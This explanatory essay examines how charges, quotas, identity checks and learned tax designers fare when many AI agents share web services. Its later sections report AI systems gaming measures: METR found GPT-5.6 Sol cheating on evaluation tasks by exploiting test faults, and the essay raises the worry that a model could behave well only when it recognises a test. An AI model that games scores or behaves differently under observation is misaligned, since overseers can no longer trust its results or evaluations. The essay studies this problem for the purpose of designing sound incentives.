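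The paper's abstract claims an improvement on Saez's taxes, but in the main results the planner did worse than the Saez benchmark. In the version with seven tax brackets, the planner's schedule raised welfare by 93 percent over current US rates. The researchers' Saez benchmark, a schedule found by searching around the planner's, raised it by 114 percent. Karten and colleagues report that the planner fell 10 to 35 percent short of the Saez optimum across their two settings, which is still respectable for a small model with no training in taxation. The large gain over US rates is weak evidence about actual US taxes, because the welfare measure includes a penalty whenever the model judges that a persona would be dissatisfied.

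### A learned Pigouvian tax

Hua, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *LOPT*, aimed directly at externalities. The name stands for Learning Optimal Pigovian Tax, and the setting is a sequential social dilemma, a game played over time in which each agent gains from behaviour that harms the group. They define the externality of agent i's action as

Eᵢ = Q*(s, a*) − Q(s, a*₋ᵢ, aᵢ)

Here s is the state of the game, and Q is the total reward that all agents can expect from then on. The first term is Q when everyone takes the best joint action, a*. The second is Q when agent i takes its actual action, aᵢ, and the others still follow a*. The difference is the reward the group loses because of agent i's choice.

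This differs slightly from Pigou's measure, because the group's total includes agent i's own gain. Suppose the shared service is at its best level of 500 requests a second and a newcomer adds 100. The newcomer gains 400 cents, since each request is now worth 4 cents, and the others lose 500. The total falls by 100 cents, so E is 100. A newcomer that paid 100 cents would still be 300 cents ahead, whereas a payment of 500 would deter it. E can't fall below zero, because no joint action gives a higher total than the best one, so it doesn't measure how large a reward a helpful agent should get.

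The designer does not calculate E, however. At every step it observes the whole game, including each agent's action and reward, and chooses a tax rate θᵢ and an allowance share δᵢ for each agent. Agent i's reward then changes by

Fᵢ = −θᵢ × rᵢ + δᵢ × Σⱼ θⱼ × rⱼ

so the agent pays a share of its own reward and receives a share of what everyone pays. A "bank" lets the designer save revenue and pay it out later. The designer's own reward is the sum of all agents' rewards, and it learns by trial and error which rates raise that sum. A penalty discourages it from letting taxes and allowances drift far apart.

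The simplest test was Escape Room, a game that Yang and colleagues devised. An agent earns 10 points by leaving through a door, but the door opens only while others pull a lever, and pulling it costs each of them 1 point. The best total is 9 points with two agents and 8 with three, two of whom must pull. Selfish learners stay where they are or rush to a closed door. If the designer takes half of the winner's 10 points and gives them to the agent at the lever, the two agents end up with 5 and 4 points, so one has reason to leave and the other to pull. LOPT reached the best total in both versions, and its agents escaped in a single step.

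In Cleanup, agents earn a point for each apple they pick, but apples grow more slowly as waste builds up in a river, and cleaning the river earns nothing. Hua and colleagues tested two agents on each of two small maps and five on a larger one. They compared LOPT with ordinary learners, Yang's gift-giving agents, and agents built to dislike inequality, model one another or be curious about one another. Their graphs show LOPT close to the best possible result on both small maps and ahead of the three other methods tested on the large one. In one game on the large map, a single agent cleaned full-time and received large allowances, two split their time between cleaning and picking, and two picked apples and paid heavy taxes.

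The smallest map is a weak test because several other methods also came close to the best result there. Baseline scores can also depend on the implementation. *D3C* (2020), a paper on another way to align learning agents, reports that an ordinary learner did well in Yang's version of Cleanup, although Yang and colleagues had found that ordinary learners fell short. The larger map is better evidence for LOPT, but it still involves only five agents.

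The results also don't show that the designer measured the externality. Hua and colleagues offer a proof that maximising total reward leads to a tax "qualitatively equivalent" to the ideal one, but the proof leaves out the agents' influence on one another, which is the source of an externality. At most, it shows that the designer will make the socially best action the most rewarding, and taxes of very different sizes can do that. In the two-agent Escape Room, for example, any tax of between 10 and 100 percent on the winner, given to the agent at the lever, leaves both agents better off than standing still.

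A web host would also struggle to copy the method, because it can't see what a request is worth to an operator and so can't tax a share of that value. It could instead have the designer maximise something the host can measure, such as the number of requests answered within a second. But someone would then have to judge how well that measure substitutes for the value of the requests, much as Baumol and Oates's regulator has to pick a target.

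### Learned prices, gifts and permits

*AI-driven Prices for Externalities and Sustainability in Production Markets* (Danassis, Filos-Ratsikas and colleagues, 2021) describes a simulated fish market in which a designer sets the prices. Eight harvesters catch four kinds of fish and sell them to eight classes of buyers. An ordinary market price balances each period's supply and demand but does not reflect the fish that today's catch would have produced. The designer sees the stocks, the harvesters' efforts and the buyers' budgets, and chooses prices to promote a weighted mix of harvesters' income, buyers' satisfaction, fairness and healthy stocks. A government could implement these prices by taxing or subsidising the difference from the market price.

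With equal weights, the designer did significantly better than market prices at sustaining the fish, especially when they were scarce. Harvesters and buyers each lost about 7 percent. Unlike LOPT's designer, this one needs someone to set how much the fish stocks matter, because its objective includes conserving them.

Yang and colleagues used no central designer. Each of their agents can give rewards to the others and learns which gifts bring it more reward in the end. Adding "give a reward" to an agent's list of actions works badly, since the recipient may change its behaviour only many games later, when the giver no longer connects the change with the gift. The chain-rule calculation makes that connection. In Escape Room, the agents came close to the best totals. In Cleanup, one agent learned to clean while the other picked nearly all the apples and rewarded the cleaner. The outcome resembles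 a Coasean payment, except that the agents don't negotiate and the recipient can't refuse.

A designer can also learn to manage a cap instead of a charge. In *Carbon Market Simulation with Adaptive Mechanism Design*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2024) simulated governments that learn to allocate carbon credits to firms, which produce goods and trade the credits. They report that the governments learned to balance productivity, equality and emissions. If Montgomery's theorem holds in such a market, how the governments divide credits among firms should mainly affect equality, while emissions should depend on how many credits they issue.

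### When new agents arrive

Zheng and colleagues' designer learned tax schedules that closely fitted the population. When the two most skilled agents began in the half of the map with more resources, it taxed incomes of 204 to 510 coins less than low incomes, but it taxed those incomes more when the two agents began in the other half. The researchers saw this as evidence of adaptability, and within training it is. But a host that had learned its charges from one set of agents would have little reason to trust those charges after operators switched to a new model.

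*The AI Economist* (2020), the earlier version of the work, reports a rare test of a learned tax on a different population, people recruited online who played a simplified version of the game. The tax still worked, balancing equality and productivity about as well as Saez's formula did, but it largely lost its advantage over the formula on that measure.

A subtler problem is that an incentive that works well removes the bad behaviour its designer needs to see to keep recognising it. At intervals during training, Yang and colleagues paired an apple-picker from Cleanup with three scripted agents: one cleaned the river, one fired its cleaning beam but missed the waste, and one just moved around. For much of the training, the picker gave the agent that cleaned much larger rewards than the one that missed, but after 40,000 games it was rewarding misses too. Yang and colleagues suspect that the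 picker had "forgotten" the difference because its real partner had become a reliable cleaner by then. They suggest making agents keep experimenting so that mistakes continue to occur, but a host can't ask other people's agents to make mistakes on purpose.

Noise is easier to handle than new agents. When Danassis and colleagues gave their designer only rough estimates of what buyers wanted, harvesters and buyers lost a further 2 to 5 percentage points. But the designer was trained on these rough estimates, so the test doesn't show how it would perform if something changed after training.

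A designer could keep learning after the population changes, but that takes time. Karten and colleagues' planner changed taxes about 47 times in the run with 128 steps between changes. A host that held each charge for an hour would need about two days to make that many changes, and some agents' traffic could change several times before then.

### When agents try to teach the designer

Zheng and colleagues' agents avoided taxes, but they had little reason to manipulate the designer's learning because they maximised their reward within one game, while the designer's training ran over many. An operator that expects to use a service for years has reason to consider how its behaviour now will affect later taxes.

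In the shared-service example, the 99 senders keep 25 cents a second between them under a 5-cent charge and 99 cents without one. If they all stop sending whenever the host tries a charge, the host sees the service's total gain drop to zero and concludes that charges are harmful. The strike costs the senders 25 cents a second while the trial lasts, but once the host gives up, they are 74 cents a second better off than under the charge. Each sender would be tempted to break the strike, because a request on an idle service is worth nearly 10 cents. That temptation protects the host unless the senders can coordinate or one of them is large enough to distort the trial alone.

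Agents can learn to exert this kind of influence. Yang and colleagues paired one of their gift-giving agents with an ordinary learner in a repeated prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player gains by defecting but both do better if both cooperate. The gift-giver learned to reward its partner for cooperating while defecting itself. The ordinary learner was in the same position as a designer that adapts to its experience without accounting for who is shaping it. Yang and colleagues leave open how to prevent such exploitation. A host could make manipulation harder by testing charges at random times on randomly chosen traffic, so that operators can't tell which responses it is learning from.

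### When people disagree about the goal

*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) points out that any ranking of learned taxes depends on the chosen social objective and on agents responding only in ways the simulation allows. On the open web, agents can respond in other ways, such as posing as human readers or moving to another site. Even in a closed simulation, the choice of objective can matter more than how well the system learns. Danassis and colleagues trained the same fishery designer with different goals and compared the results with market prices.

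| What the designer maximised | Harvesters' welfare | Buyers' welfare |
|---|---|---|
| All four goals equally | −7% | −7% |
| Harvesters' welfare | −2% | −25% |
| Buyers' welfare | −73% | +15% |
| Fish stocks | −31% | +1% |
| Fairness | −34% | +3% |

Harvesters lose in every row, but by very different amounts, so they would have good reason to argue about the weights. A better learning algorithm can't settle that argument. On a website, the dispute might be over how to weigh a human reader's delay against an agent's finished task.

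*Human-centered mechanism design with Democratic AI* (2022), a DeepMind study, took its goal from the preferences of the people affected. Participants played an economic game for real money. They started with unequal wealth and could contribute to a shared fund. A learning system was trained to design a rule for paying out the proceeds that would win a majority vote among the players. Its rule reduced the initial inequality, penalised people who contributed little, and was more popular than several standard rules and rules designed by human players. A rule can both reduce inequality and penalise low contributions by paying people according to the share of their wealth they contribute, so that someone who gives 2 of 2 coins receives more than someone who gives 4 of 10.

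A majority can also vote to exploit everyone else. Karten and colleagues had three simulated workers elect one of their number as the planner, who set taxes. Two of them kept electing each other, and the third ended up with about 25 percent less utility. In a version with 100 workers, the planner changed almost every year, and welfare rose or fell with the quality of the new planner's tax schedule. The players in DeepMind's game had all lived under the rule they voted on. A vote among a website's heaviest users would exclude most of the readers those users slow down.

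## What if one operator can run thousands of copies?

An operator could also win a vote among a website's users by starting more agents, if each agent had a vote. In September 2026 Anthropic reported that about 30,000 agents were running at once on one of its internal platforms. That figure doesn't measure traffic to other people's servers, but it shows how many copies one firm can already run. If the host of the shared service allowed every agent ten requests a second, those 30,000 agents could send 300,000 requests a second to a service that works best at 500.

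If one operator can run many copies cheaply, some rules fail and others still work, depending on how each rule treats one large user compared with several small ones.

### When splitting pays

Suppose the host wants to spare small users from paying. Each identity (an account, key or address that the host treats as one user) gets 10 free requests a second and pays 5 cents for each request beyond that. An operator that wants 50 requests a second pays for 40 of them, or 200 cents a second. With two identities it pays for 30, and with five it pays nothing. Each additional identity, up to the fifth, saves 50 cents a second, so an identity that costs 10 dollars to set up pays for itself in 20 seconds.

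Let C(x) be the charge on an identity that sends x requests. Splitting never pays if

C(x + y) ≤ C(x) + C(y)

for every x and y. In words, the charge on a sum must be no more than the sum of the charges. The free tier fails because one identity pays 200 cents for 50 requests, while five identities pay nothing for 10 each.

Operators can also merge by sharing one identity. Suppose each identity pays a registration fee of 100 cents plus 3 cents per request. Nobody gains by splitting, but ten small operators that share an account save 900 cents in fees. The host then sees one large customer and can't tell which of the ten sent a harmful burst. Merging never saves money if C(x + y) ≥ C(x) + C(y), where C(x) is the total charge to one identity for x requests.

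A charge that meets both conditions must make the two sides equal, so n requests must cost n times as much as one. This gives C(x) = t × x, where t is the price of one request. Only a charge proportional to use gives operators no reason to split or merge.

| Rule | Operator with one identity | Same operator with more identities |
|---|---|---|
| Quota of 10 requests a second per identity | Sends 10 requests | Sends 50 with five identities |
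| 10 free requests, then 5 cents each | Pays 200 cents for 50 requests | Pays nothing with five identities |
| Progressive rate: 2 cents each for the first 100 requests, then 8 cents | Pays 1,000 cents for 200 requests | Pays 400 cents with two identities |
| Five free allowances per agent, worth 5 cents each | Receives 25 cents' worth | Receives 25,000 cents' worth with 1,000 agents |
| One vote per agent | Casts 1 vote | Casts 1,000 votes with 1,000 agents |
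| 5 cents per request | Pays 250 cents for 50 requests | Pays 250 cents with any number |

Equal shares for each TCP connection fail in the same way, since a user can open more connections.

A drawback of proportional charges is that they rule out the lower rate that suits large senders, because a discount for size rewards merging. A host that can't verify who is large has to charge everyone 5 cents. With nine equal senders, this cuts traffic from 500 requests a second to 450 and reduces the total gain by 1 percent. The loss becomes serious only when one or two senders dominate.

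Voting is harder to fix. In quadratic voting, each participant gets a budget of credits and uses n² of them to cast n votes on an issue, which encourages people to save their credits for the issues that matter most to them. One identity needs 100 credits to cast ten votes, but ten identities casting one vote each need only 10 in total. A host could give each operator votes in proportion to what it pays. Splitting into more identities would then gain an operator nothing, but the heaviest users would have control. Giving each person an equal vote would require a way to count distinct people.

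### One party posing as many

Computer scientists call it a Sybil attack when one party uses many false identities. Douceur, in *The Sybil Attack* (2002), asked how a computer could tell whether two strangers on a network were separate parties. Without outside help, the computer can only set them a task that one party could not do alone.

Suppose a host makes every newcomer solve a puzzle that takes a cheap laptop a minute. An operator with 10,000 times the laptop's computing power can solve 10,000 puzzles in that minute and pass as 10,000 newcomers. If the host tests newcomers one at a time, even the laptop's owner can create any number of identities by solving one puzzle after another.

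Letting members vouch for newcomers doesn't help much. If ten members must vouch for each newcomer, ten dishonest members can admit as many false identities as they like. A lone attacker with only a laptop can also exploit the rule if members test newcomers at different times. With 1,000 honest members, the attacker can present a different identity to each group of ten, and each group will vouch for the one it tested, giving the attacker 100 identities.

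Douceur concluded that Sybil attacks are always possible without a trusted authority, unless all parties have nearly equal resources and everyone tests every identity at the same time. He considered those conditions unrealistic for large networks, and they are no more realistic for AI agents, whose operators range from households to firms with their own data centres.

The authority can be implicit. For example, a host that limits requests per internet address relies on the organisations that hand out addresses, and on addresses being scarce. Douceur warned that such a system can fail when someone changes the address scheme for unrelated reasons. *A Survey of Solutions to the Sybil Attack* reports that the remedy researchers cite most often is certification by a trusted body. It also points out that Douceur gave no method for ensuring that each party gets only one certificate.

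A host can avoid the problem if its rule passes the splitting test. A puzzle for each newcomer fails the test, but a puzzle for each request passes because the sender's computing time is proportional to the number of requests. One identity with 1,000 requests does as much work as 1,000 identities with one request each. However, this work is wasted, whereas a 5-cent payment goes to somebody. The puzzles also slow down readers with old phones.

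### False names in auctions

In the earlier Vickrey-Clarke auction for three places, where winners pay for what the other bidders lose, agent A paid 4 cents for two places. Entering its two requests under separate names would have raised A's total payment to 6 cents, because each name would have kept out C's 3-cent request and been charged 3 cents.

The result changes when a bidder needs several things at once. Suppose a service can answer two requests in the next second. Agent A has to reserve a flight and a connecting train together, so getting both requests answered is worth 8 cents to it and getting just one answered is worth nothing. Agent B would gain 2 cents from having both of its requests answered. If both agents bid honestly, A wins and pays 2 cents.

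Now B enters under two names and bids 8 cents for a single place under each. Both bids win because they add up to 16 cents. If either bid were removed, the best remaining total would be 8 cents, which is what the other bid already contributes. Under the rule, neither bid reduces the value going to the others, so B pays nothing. The places go to an agent that values them at 2 cents instead of one that values them at 8. B takes a risk, because if a third agent bid 5 cents for one place, B would pay 10 cents in total.

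Yokoo, Sakurai and Matsubara (2004), in *The Effect of False-name Bids in Combinatorial Auctions*, showed that this weakness is general. They proved that no auction of combinations can always give the items to the bidders who value them most and also ensure that nobody gains by bidding under several names. The Vickrey-Clarke rule prevents this gain if each bidder adds less to the total value when more bidders are already present. Ordinary page requests probably meet this condition, since an agent's next page is usually worth less to it than the last one. The condition fails when an agent needs computing power, a dataset and a priority slot for the same task.

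The price of safety can be high. Iwasaki, Conitzer and colleagues (2010), in *Worst-case efficiency ratio in false-name-proof combinatorial auction mechanisms*, found that under fairly mild assumptions a false-name-proof auction of m different items can guarantee at most

2/(m + 1)

of the possible value. That is half for three items and a tenth for 19. They also designed an auction that reaches this limit when each bidder wants one particular combination and nothing else. These are guarantees for the worst possible set of bidders, so the usual loss may be much smaller. A host that sells access at a fixed price per request doesn't need such an auction, but it has to find the right price some other way.

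### Penalties for a disposable identity

Suppose a violation gains the operator g, the host catches it with probability p, and the only penalty is the loss of an identity that costs c to replace. The operator expects to come out ahead by g − p × c, so the penalty deters it only if

p × c ≥ g

If an agent gains 2 dollars by breaking an archive's limits, and the archive catches half of all violations, the penalty c must be at least 4 dollars to deter the agent. But if the operator can replace a caught account for 1 cent, it keeps almost the full 2 dollars. Better detection would not help, because even if the archive caught every violation, the operator would lose only 1 cent each time.

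Heavier penalties don't help either. An operator that faces a fine larger than c, the cost of a new account, can abandon the identity and start again, so it never loses more than c. Graduated sanctions therefore stop working at the first step that costs the operator more than c.

A good reputation can deter an operator from discarding an identity, but only if newcomers get worse treatment than established users. If a host gives a new account full access on its first day, an operator loses nothing by discarding an old one. The economist Eric Friedman and the computer scientist Paul Resnick analysed this problem in *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms* (2001). When people can change names freely, a community has to distrust all newcomers, which harms the honest ones too.

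A deposit raises c directly. If the archive catches only one violation in ten, a deposit of 20 dollars is enough to deter a gain of 2 dollars. At 5 percent interest, that deposit costs an honest operator 1 dollar a year, plus an average of 20 cents if the archive wrongly seizes one deposit in a hundred. Douceur saw a similar advantage in testing disk space instead of computing speed. A host can keep checking that a newcomer still stores the data it was given, and the newcomer can't use the same space to support a second identity in the meantime. A rich operator can still afford many deposits, so the deposit should rise in proportion to the number of requests an identity may send. One account with a limit of 1,000 requests would then need the same total deposit as 1,000 accounts with a limit of one request each.

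Age requirements are weaker because software can wait at almost no expense. OpenClaw's registry required accounts to be a week old, but an operator that opens a new account every day will always have one ready after the first week. If people sell old accounts, c can't be higher than the price of one.

Tracing copies to their operator produces the largest increase in the penalty the operator can face. An operator with 1,000 accounts loses very little when a host closes one of them. If the host can identify and close all 1,000 together, the operator loses everything it expected to gain from that service. If the law also makes the operator liable, a court can make it pay from its other assets. Both penalties require someone to know who the operator is.

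### Signatures and proof of personhood

Web Bot Auth, the scheme behind the signed requests in Pay Per Crawl, lets a crawler prove which key it holds. According to Cloudflare, the crawler's operator creates a pair of keys, publishes one and keeps the other secret. The operator then registers the address of the public key and signs each request with the secret one. The signature covers the website's name and an expiry time, an hour later in Cloudflare's example, so an eavesdropper can't reuse it on another website or after it expires.

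This prevents one operator from posing as another, but one operator can still pose as many because a program can create a thousand pairs of keys in moments. Whoever keeps the register has to check that two applicants aren't the same operator, which is harder because shell companies are cheap to set up.

Srinivasan points out that Web Bot Auth identifies only the company that runs a bot. If a million households use the same company's assistant, a website can't ban one household's agent without banning them all. She describes a second standard, CAIP-122, which lets an agent prove that it controls a particular digital wallet and build up a record across many websites. The payment protocol x402, which had handled more than 75 million transactions by December 2025, added support for CAIP-122 that month. Srinivasan argues that a wallet's signature shows which user authorised an agent. But a user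 can open any number of wallets for free, so the signature proves that the agent has the same wallet as last time, without showing that its user has only one.

An identifier that named both the operator and the copy would be more useful to a host. The host could add up all the traffic from one operator and stop a single faulty copy without blocking the rest.

Operators can also leave their requests unsigned. If the host assumes unsigned requests come from people, an agent that has used up its quota can drop its signature and continue. If the host refuses unsigned requests, it also shuts out ordinary readers who have no way to prove they are human.

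Many websites would respond by requiring visitors to log in. Shahidi and colleagues note that a person can log in and then hand the account to an agent, and can open another account after a ban. As an alternative, they describe proof of personhood, which gives each person one credential. The World Foundation scans people's irises to check they have not registered before, and an app then lets them prove they are unique.

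Such a credential would fix quotas and votes, because a person with a thousand agents would still have one quota and one vote. It would not show whether a person or an agent had sent a request. People could also rent out their credentials, and c would then be the rental price. Shahidi and colleagues think these systems can stop Sybil attacks while preserving privacy, but only after mass adoption and a large restructuring of existing services. People would also have to trust whoever runs the scanners, and they could not replace their irises if the scan data leaked.

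Signatures raise privacy concerns even without biometrics. If an agent signs with the same wallet everywhere, websites can compare records and follow its user from a medical site to a job board. Someone using an ordinary browser can at least try to avoid this tracking.

Identity checks could also make the web less open. Srinivasan warns of a new cartel if only agents approved by a few identity providers can get in, and she wants easier registration and exemptions for hobbyists and small developers. But an exemption for small users is another free tier. If it covered anyone making fewer than 1,000 requests a day, a student's crawler would qualify, but so would each crawler of an operator that split its traffic among a thousand of them. Leaving agents unidentified could also reduce openness, because website owners who can't tell good agents from bad ones may put more of their pages behind logins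 and paywalls.

### Agents that look like browsers

Amazon sued Perplexity in November 2025 over an assistant in the Comet browser that can shop in a customer's Amazon account. Amazon complained that the assistant used password-protected accounts without identifying itself as an agent. In March 2026 a federal court in California ordered Perplexity to keep the assistant out of those accounts while the case continued. The judge held that Amazon had not authorised the access, even if its customers had.

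The Ninth Circuit appeals court lifted that order on 4 August. Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026) explains that the decision depended on how the software works. The assistant sends screenshots from the customer's computer to Perplexity's servers, which send back instructions. Only the customer's computer communicates with Amazon, so the judges concluded that the customer, not Perplexity, "accessed" Amazon's computers under the federal law against computer intrusion. They left open claims based on contract, and whether the result would differ for an agent with more autonomy or one whose developer's servers contacted the website directly.

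The digital-rights group EFF, which had filed a brief in the case, welcomed the ruling as correct on both the law and the technology. On 18 August, Amazon asked the full court to rehear the case, FindLaw reported. MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026) reported that the court left the ruling in place in September. Amazon then filed an amended complaint that relied more on contract law and accused Perplexity of misleading the appeals court. *Amazon's iOS Claims Against Perplexity Clear Dismissal Bid* (Eslinger, 2026) reported that in December a judge removed some of the new claims but let those about the assistant on iPhones and iPads proceed. No court has yet decided the whole case.

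In September 2026, Amazon used its own technical controls to block another agent, Meta's assistant Muse, after Meta declined to remove Amazon from the assistant. *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (Constantin, 2026) reports Amazon's complaints that Muse doesn't identify itself while browsing and appears to store customers' login details. When Meta launched Muse, it said the agent can't see passwords.

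In these cases, telling agents from people is a bigger problem than copying. Amazon's customers are the operators, and Amazon knows them by their accounts, so it could limit each customer's traffic however many agents that customer used. But it can't easily tell whether a person or an agent is shopping. Amazon has commercial reasons to want to know, since agents bypass the personalised product suggestions on its pages. Perplexity accused Amazon of protecting its advertising, and the appeals court found Amazon's evidence of irreparable harm weak. Requiring agents to identify themselves can protect a shared resource, but it also gives a large platform a way to keep competitors out.

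Disputes over undeclared crawlers are closer to the problem of copies. A scraper can route its requests through proxies, which are other people's computers or servers, so that one operator looks like thousands of unrelated visitors. Google has sued SerpApi, which sells data from search results, and according to Srinivasan it accuses the company of "rotating bot identities". Reddit has sued Perplexity and several firms that it says scraped data for Perplexity. One of those firms, Oxylabs, argued that its service also has legitimate uses and that it is based in Lithuania. Koenig (2026) reported in *Legit Purpose, Int'l Home Can't Stop Reddit Scraping Claims* on 3 December that a federal judge in New York had rejected those arguments. Most of Reddit's claims against Oxylabs can now proceed, though the court has yet to decide whether they are true.

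A successful lawsuit would cost a scraping firm far more than losing a few addresses, which raises c. But p, the chance of facing one, is small because few websites can afford to trace a disguised crawler to its operator and then spend years in court. Reddit can afford this, but a volunteer archive visited by the same crawlers probably can't.

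## What if agents optimise against what is measured?

An operator that signs every request and pays every bill can still avoid most of a charge by changing what it sends. The shared-service example has so far assumed that every request puts the same load on the server. Suppose instead that an ordinary request adds one unit of load and some requests add more. A unit of load is worth 10 − Q/100 cents when the total load is Q. The host can only count requests, so it charges 5 cents for each one.

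Agents then find that they can pack ten units of load into one request, for instance by asking for ten pages at once. This reduces what they pay to half a cent per unit, so load grows until another unit is worth only half a cent, at 950 units a second. Together, those units are worth 475 cents, out of a possible 2,500. The server is carrying almost twice the load it should, but the host's figures look good because it counts only 95 requests a second, less than a fifth of its target of 500.

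Packing can be honest. Fetching ten pages at once can save the server some work, and many services encourage it. The loss arises because the price is based on measured requests, while the harm depends on load. The loss is no smaller if packing takes effort. If that effort costs agents another half a cent per unit, load stops at 900 units worth 900 cents, but the packing uses up 450 of those cents.

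The host could raise its price to 50 cents per request, which would bring load back to 500 if every agent packed exactly ten units. An agent that needed a single page would then have to pay 50 cents for something worth less than 10 cents. Agents would have more reason to pack, and those that managed 100 units per request would again pay half a cent per unit.

### Why a strong incentive can backfire

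Economists have studied this problem in workplaces. *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) starts from a dispute over paying teachers by their pupils' test scores. Supporters expect teachers to work harder, while critics expect them to drop whatever the tests leave out, such as curiosity and creative thinking. Similarly, factory workers paid by the piece may neglect quality or wear out the machines.

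In the model, a worker divides effort between two tasks and cares only about the total. The worker will do some of both only if an extra hour pays the same on either task. If the employer can't measure the second task, an extra hour on it earns nothing, so an employer who wants both done must also pay nothing for an extra hour on the first. A fixed wage can therefore be best even if the employer measures the first task perfectly and the worker doesn't mind risk.

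When one task only partly displaces the other, a weaker incentive is best. Leaving out measurement error, the formula for the reward on the measured task comes to

B₁ − s × B₂

where B₁ is the value of one more unit of the measured task, B₂ is the value of one more unit of the unmeasured task, and s is how much of the unmeasured task the worker gives up for each extra unit of the measured one. Suppose that cutting a request would spare other users 5 cents of crowding, but that agents move 0.8 units of its load into the requests they still send. The best charge is then 5 − 0.8 × 5 = 1 cent. If they move the whole unit, the charge relieves nobody and should be zero.

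A fixed wage works in this model because people will do a certain amount of work without a bonus and will divide it as the employer asks. Agents are this cooperative only if their developer or operator has made them so. If they aren't, a host that drops its charge ends up with open access and a load of 1,000 units.

Holmstrom and Milgrom also offer two alternatives that suit a website better than weaker incentives. An employer that can't measure a task can restrict the activities that compete with it, and a host can limit how many pages one request may ask for. This stops the packing, but it also stops bulk requests that would have saved the server work. Alternatively, an employer can put the easily measured tasks in one job and the rest in another. A host could charge per request for simple pages, where counting works well, and send complicated searches to a separate service with its own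 limits.

Strong incentives are also safer when the people who receive them own the business, because they bear the loss if they let it run down. Franchisees of fast-food chains keep at least 90 percent of their sales revenue, while managers of company-owned restaurants typically get no explicit bonus. An operator that downloads a complete copy of an archive and searches it on its own computers is in a similar position to a franchisee, since any overload slows only its own agents.

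### Factories paid to destroy their waste

The Kyoto climate treaty created a large and expensive example. Under its Clean Development Mechanism, projects in developing countries earned credits for reducing greenhouse gases, which richer countries could buy to meet their own limits. Some projects were at factories that made the refrigerant HCFC-22 and produced HFC-23 as a waste gas. The treaty counted one ton of HFC-23 as 11,700 tons of carbon dioxide.

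A typical factory produced about 30 grams of the waste gas with each kilogram of refrigerant. Destroying that gas cost about 9 cents and earned about 0.35 credits, which were worth 3.16 euros at the 2006 price of 9 euros per credit. That was almost twice the price of the kilogram of refrigerant, which sold for about 1.60 euros.

Officials saw the danger and limited the credits to existing factories and to waste of no more than 3 percent of output. The 11 factories in the programme in spring 2006 had reported average waste of 2.99 percent for their baseline years, while DuPont had cut waste at a US factory to 1.3 percent. This comparison is only suggestive, since factories differ. *Perverse incentives under the CDM* provides stronger evidence. It compared the same factories over time and found that they produced significantly less HFC-23 when they could not claim credits for it.

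The overall damage is disputed. Carbon Pulse's *HFC-23 CDM projects may not be that bad after all, study suggests* reports that 19 of these projects received more than 540 million credits, about a third of the mechanism's total. It also describes a study by the research institute RFF, which found that some factories received too many credits after raising production in the years that set their baseline. Others received too few, so the two errors may have cancelled out.

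Factories in Russia could earn credits through a sister scheme called Joint Implementation. Lambert Schneider and Anja Kollmuss found that plants owned by two chemical companies sharply increased their waste gases once credits became available, without a matching increase in useful products, according to Scientific American's *Carbon-Credits Scheme Linked to Increased Production of Greenhouse Gases*. At one plant, SF₆ waste rose from 2 to 16.9 percent of useful output. Schneider estimates that the plants received 28 to 33 million extra credits. A credit was worth more than 20 euros in 2008 but less than 1 euro by 2015.

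The scheme could have measured the destroyed gas perfectly in all these cases. It went wrong because it paid factories for the difference between their actual emissions and an estimate of what they would have emitted otherwise, and the factories could influence that estimate. A host that paid operators to reduce their traffic would invite the same response.

### Cars that recognised the test

Volkswagen cheated on US emissions tests even though they measured nitrogen oxides, the pollutants regulators wanted to limit. Software in its diesel cars detected when a test was under way and turned the emission controls fully on only then. According to the US Environmental Protection Agency's *Learn About Volkswagen Violations*, about 590,000 cars from model years 2009 to 2016 had this software. In normal driving, some emitted up to 40 times as much nitrogen oxide as the standard allowed.

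Volkswagen's cheating lasted about six years before EPA issued its first notice of violation in September 2015. The cars had passed laboratory tests, but researchers at West Virginia University found the excess pollution by measuring exhaust while driving on ordinary roads. Volkswagen later agreed to pay a criminal penalty of $2.8 billion and $1.5 billion in civil settlements, and EPA added screening for software that cheats emissions tests to its regular checks.

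Volkswagen's engineers had to write that software deliberately, but an AI agent may find a way to score well on a measure without serving its purpose, even if nobody asked it to look for one.

### How AI models treat a score

The research organisation METR (2026) saw a model optimise against what was measured when it evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026. METR estimates a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need to do a task that the model completes half the time. It counts an attempt to raise the score as cheating if the model exploits faults in the test or uses methods that the task forbids. GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested with the same general setup.

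| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Counted as failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Counted as successes | More than 270 hours | – |

METR does not regard any of these figures as a robust measurement. Cheating is one reason, and another is that only five of the 228 tasks in the test are meant to take 16 hours or more, as The Decoder points out. METR also thinks the wording of the instructions can affect how often a model cheats. OpenAI had the right to review the post before publication, but METR says it did not change its conclusions as a result.

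METR found it partly reassuring that the cheating was fairly open, because this suggests that OpenAI would also notice something worse. METR would worry more if future models appeared to behave much better, since they might have learned to avoid detection. GPT-5.6 Sol already reasoned a good deal about its test environment. A model that behaves well only when it recognises a test would defeat a certification scheme the same way Volkswagen's cars did.

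All of this evidence comes from tests, where the model's goal is a high score. An agent that books a flight has little reason to care what the host charges unless its operator tells it to save money or a developer trains it to. The simulated taxpayers in *The AI Economist* are a closer comparison, since they moved income between years to pay less tax, but they learned by maximising their income after tax. A direct experiment would give agents the same tasks under three conditions: a free service, a charge per request and a charge per unit of load. If they packed more load into each request only when charged per request, the charge would be the likely cause.

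### Charging for something closer to the harm

If a host charged 5 cents per unit of load, a request with ten units would cost 50 cents, which would remove the reward for packing. Load would return to 500. In the example, that change in load is worth 2,025 cents a second, so the host could spend up to about 4 cents per unit on metering and still benefit.

Load can be awkward to charge for because the host may not know how long a search will occupy the server until it finishes. In that case, the agent can't see the price before deciding whether to search. The host could quote an estimate and absorb any error, or it could stop the search when the charge reaches a maximum set by the agent, which wastes the work already done. Server time is also only a proxy for harm, because the same search does more harm during a rush than at night. Cloudflare's recent trials pay publishers per use instead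 of per crawl. This ties the charge less closely to that harm, because the trials are meant to reward content.

Another approach is to use several measures at once. Suppose an ordinary request fetches ten records from a database and puts one unit of load on the server. A bulk request fetches 100 records and a difficult search returns only one, but each puts ten units of load on the server. The table shows the charge for each request, in cents.

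| Rule | Ordinary request | Bulk request | Difficult search |
|---|---|---|---|
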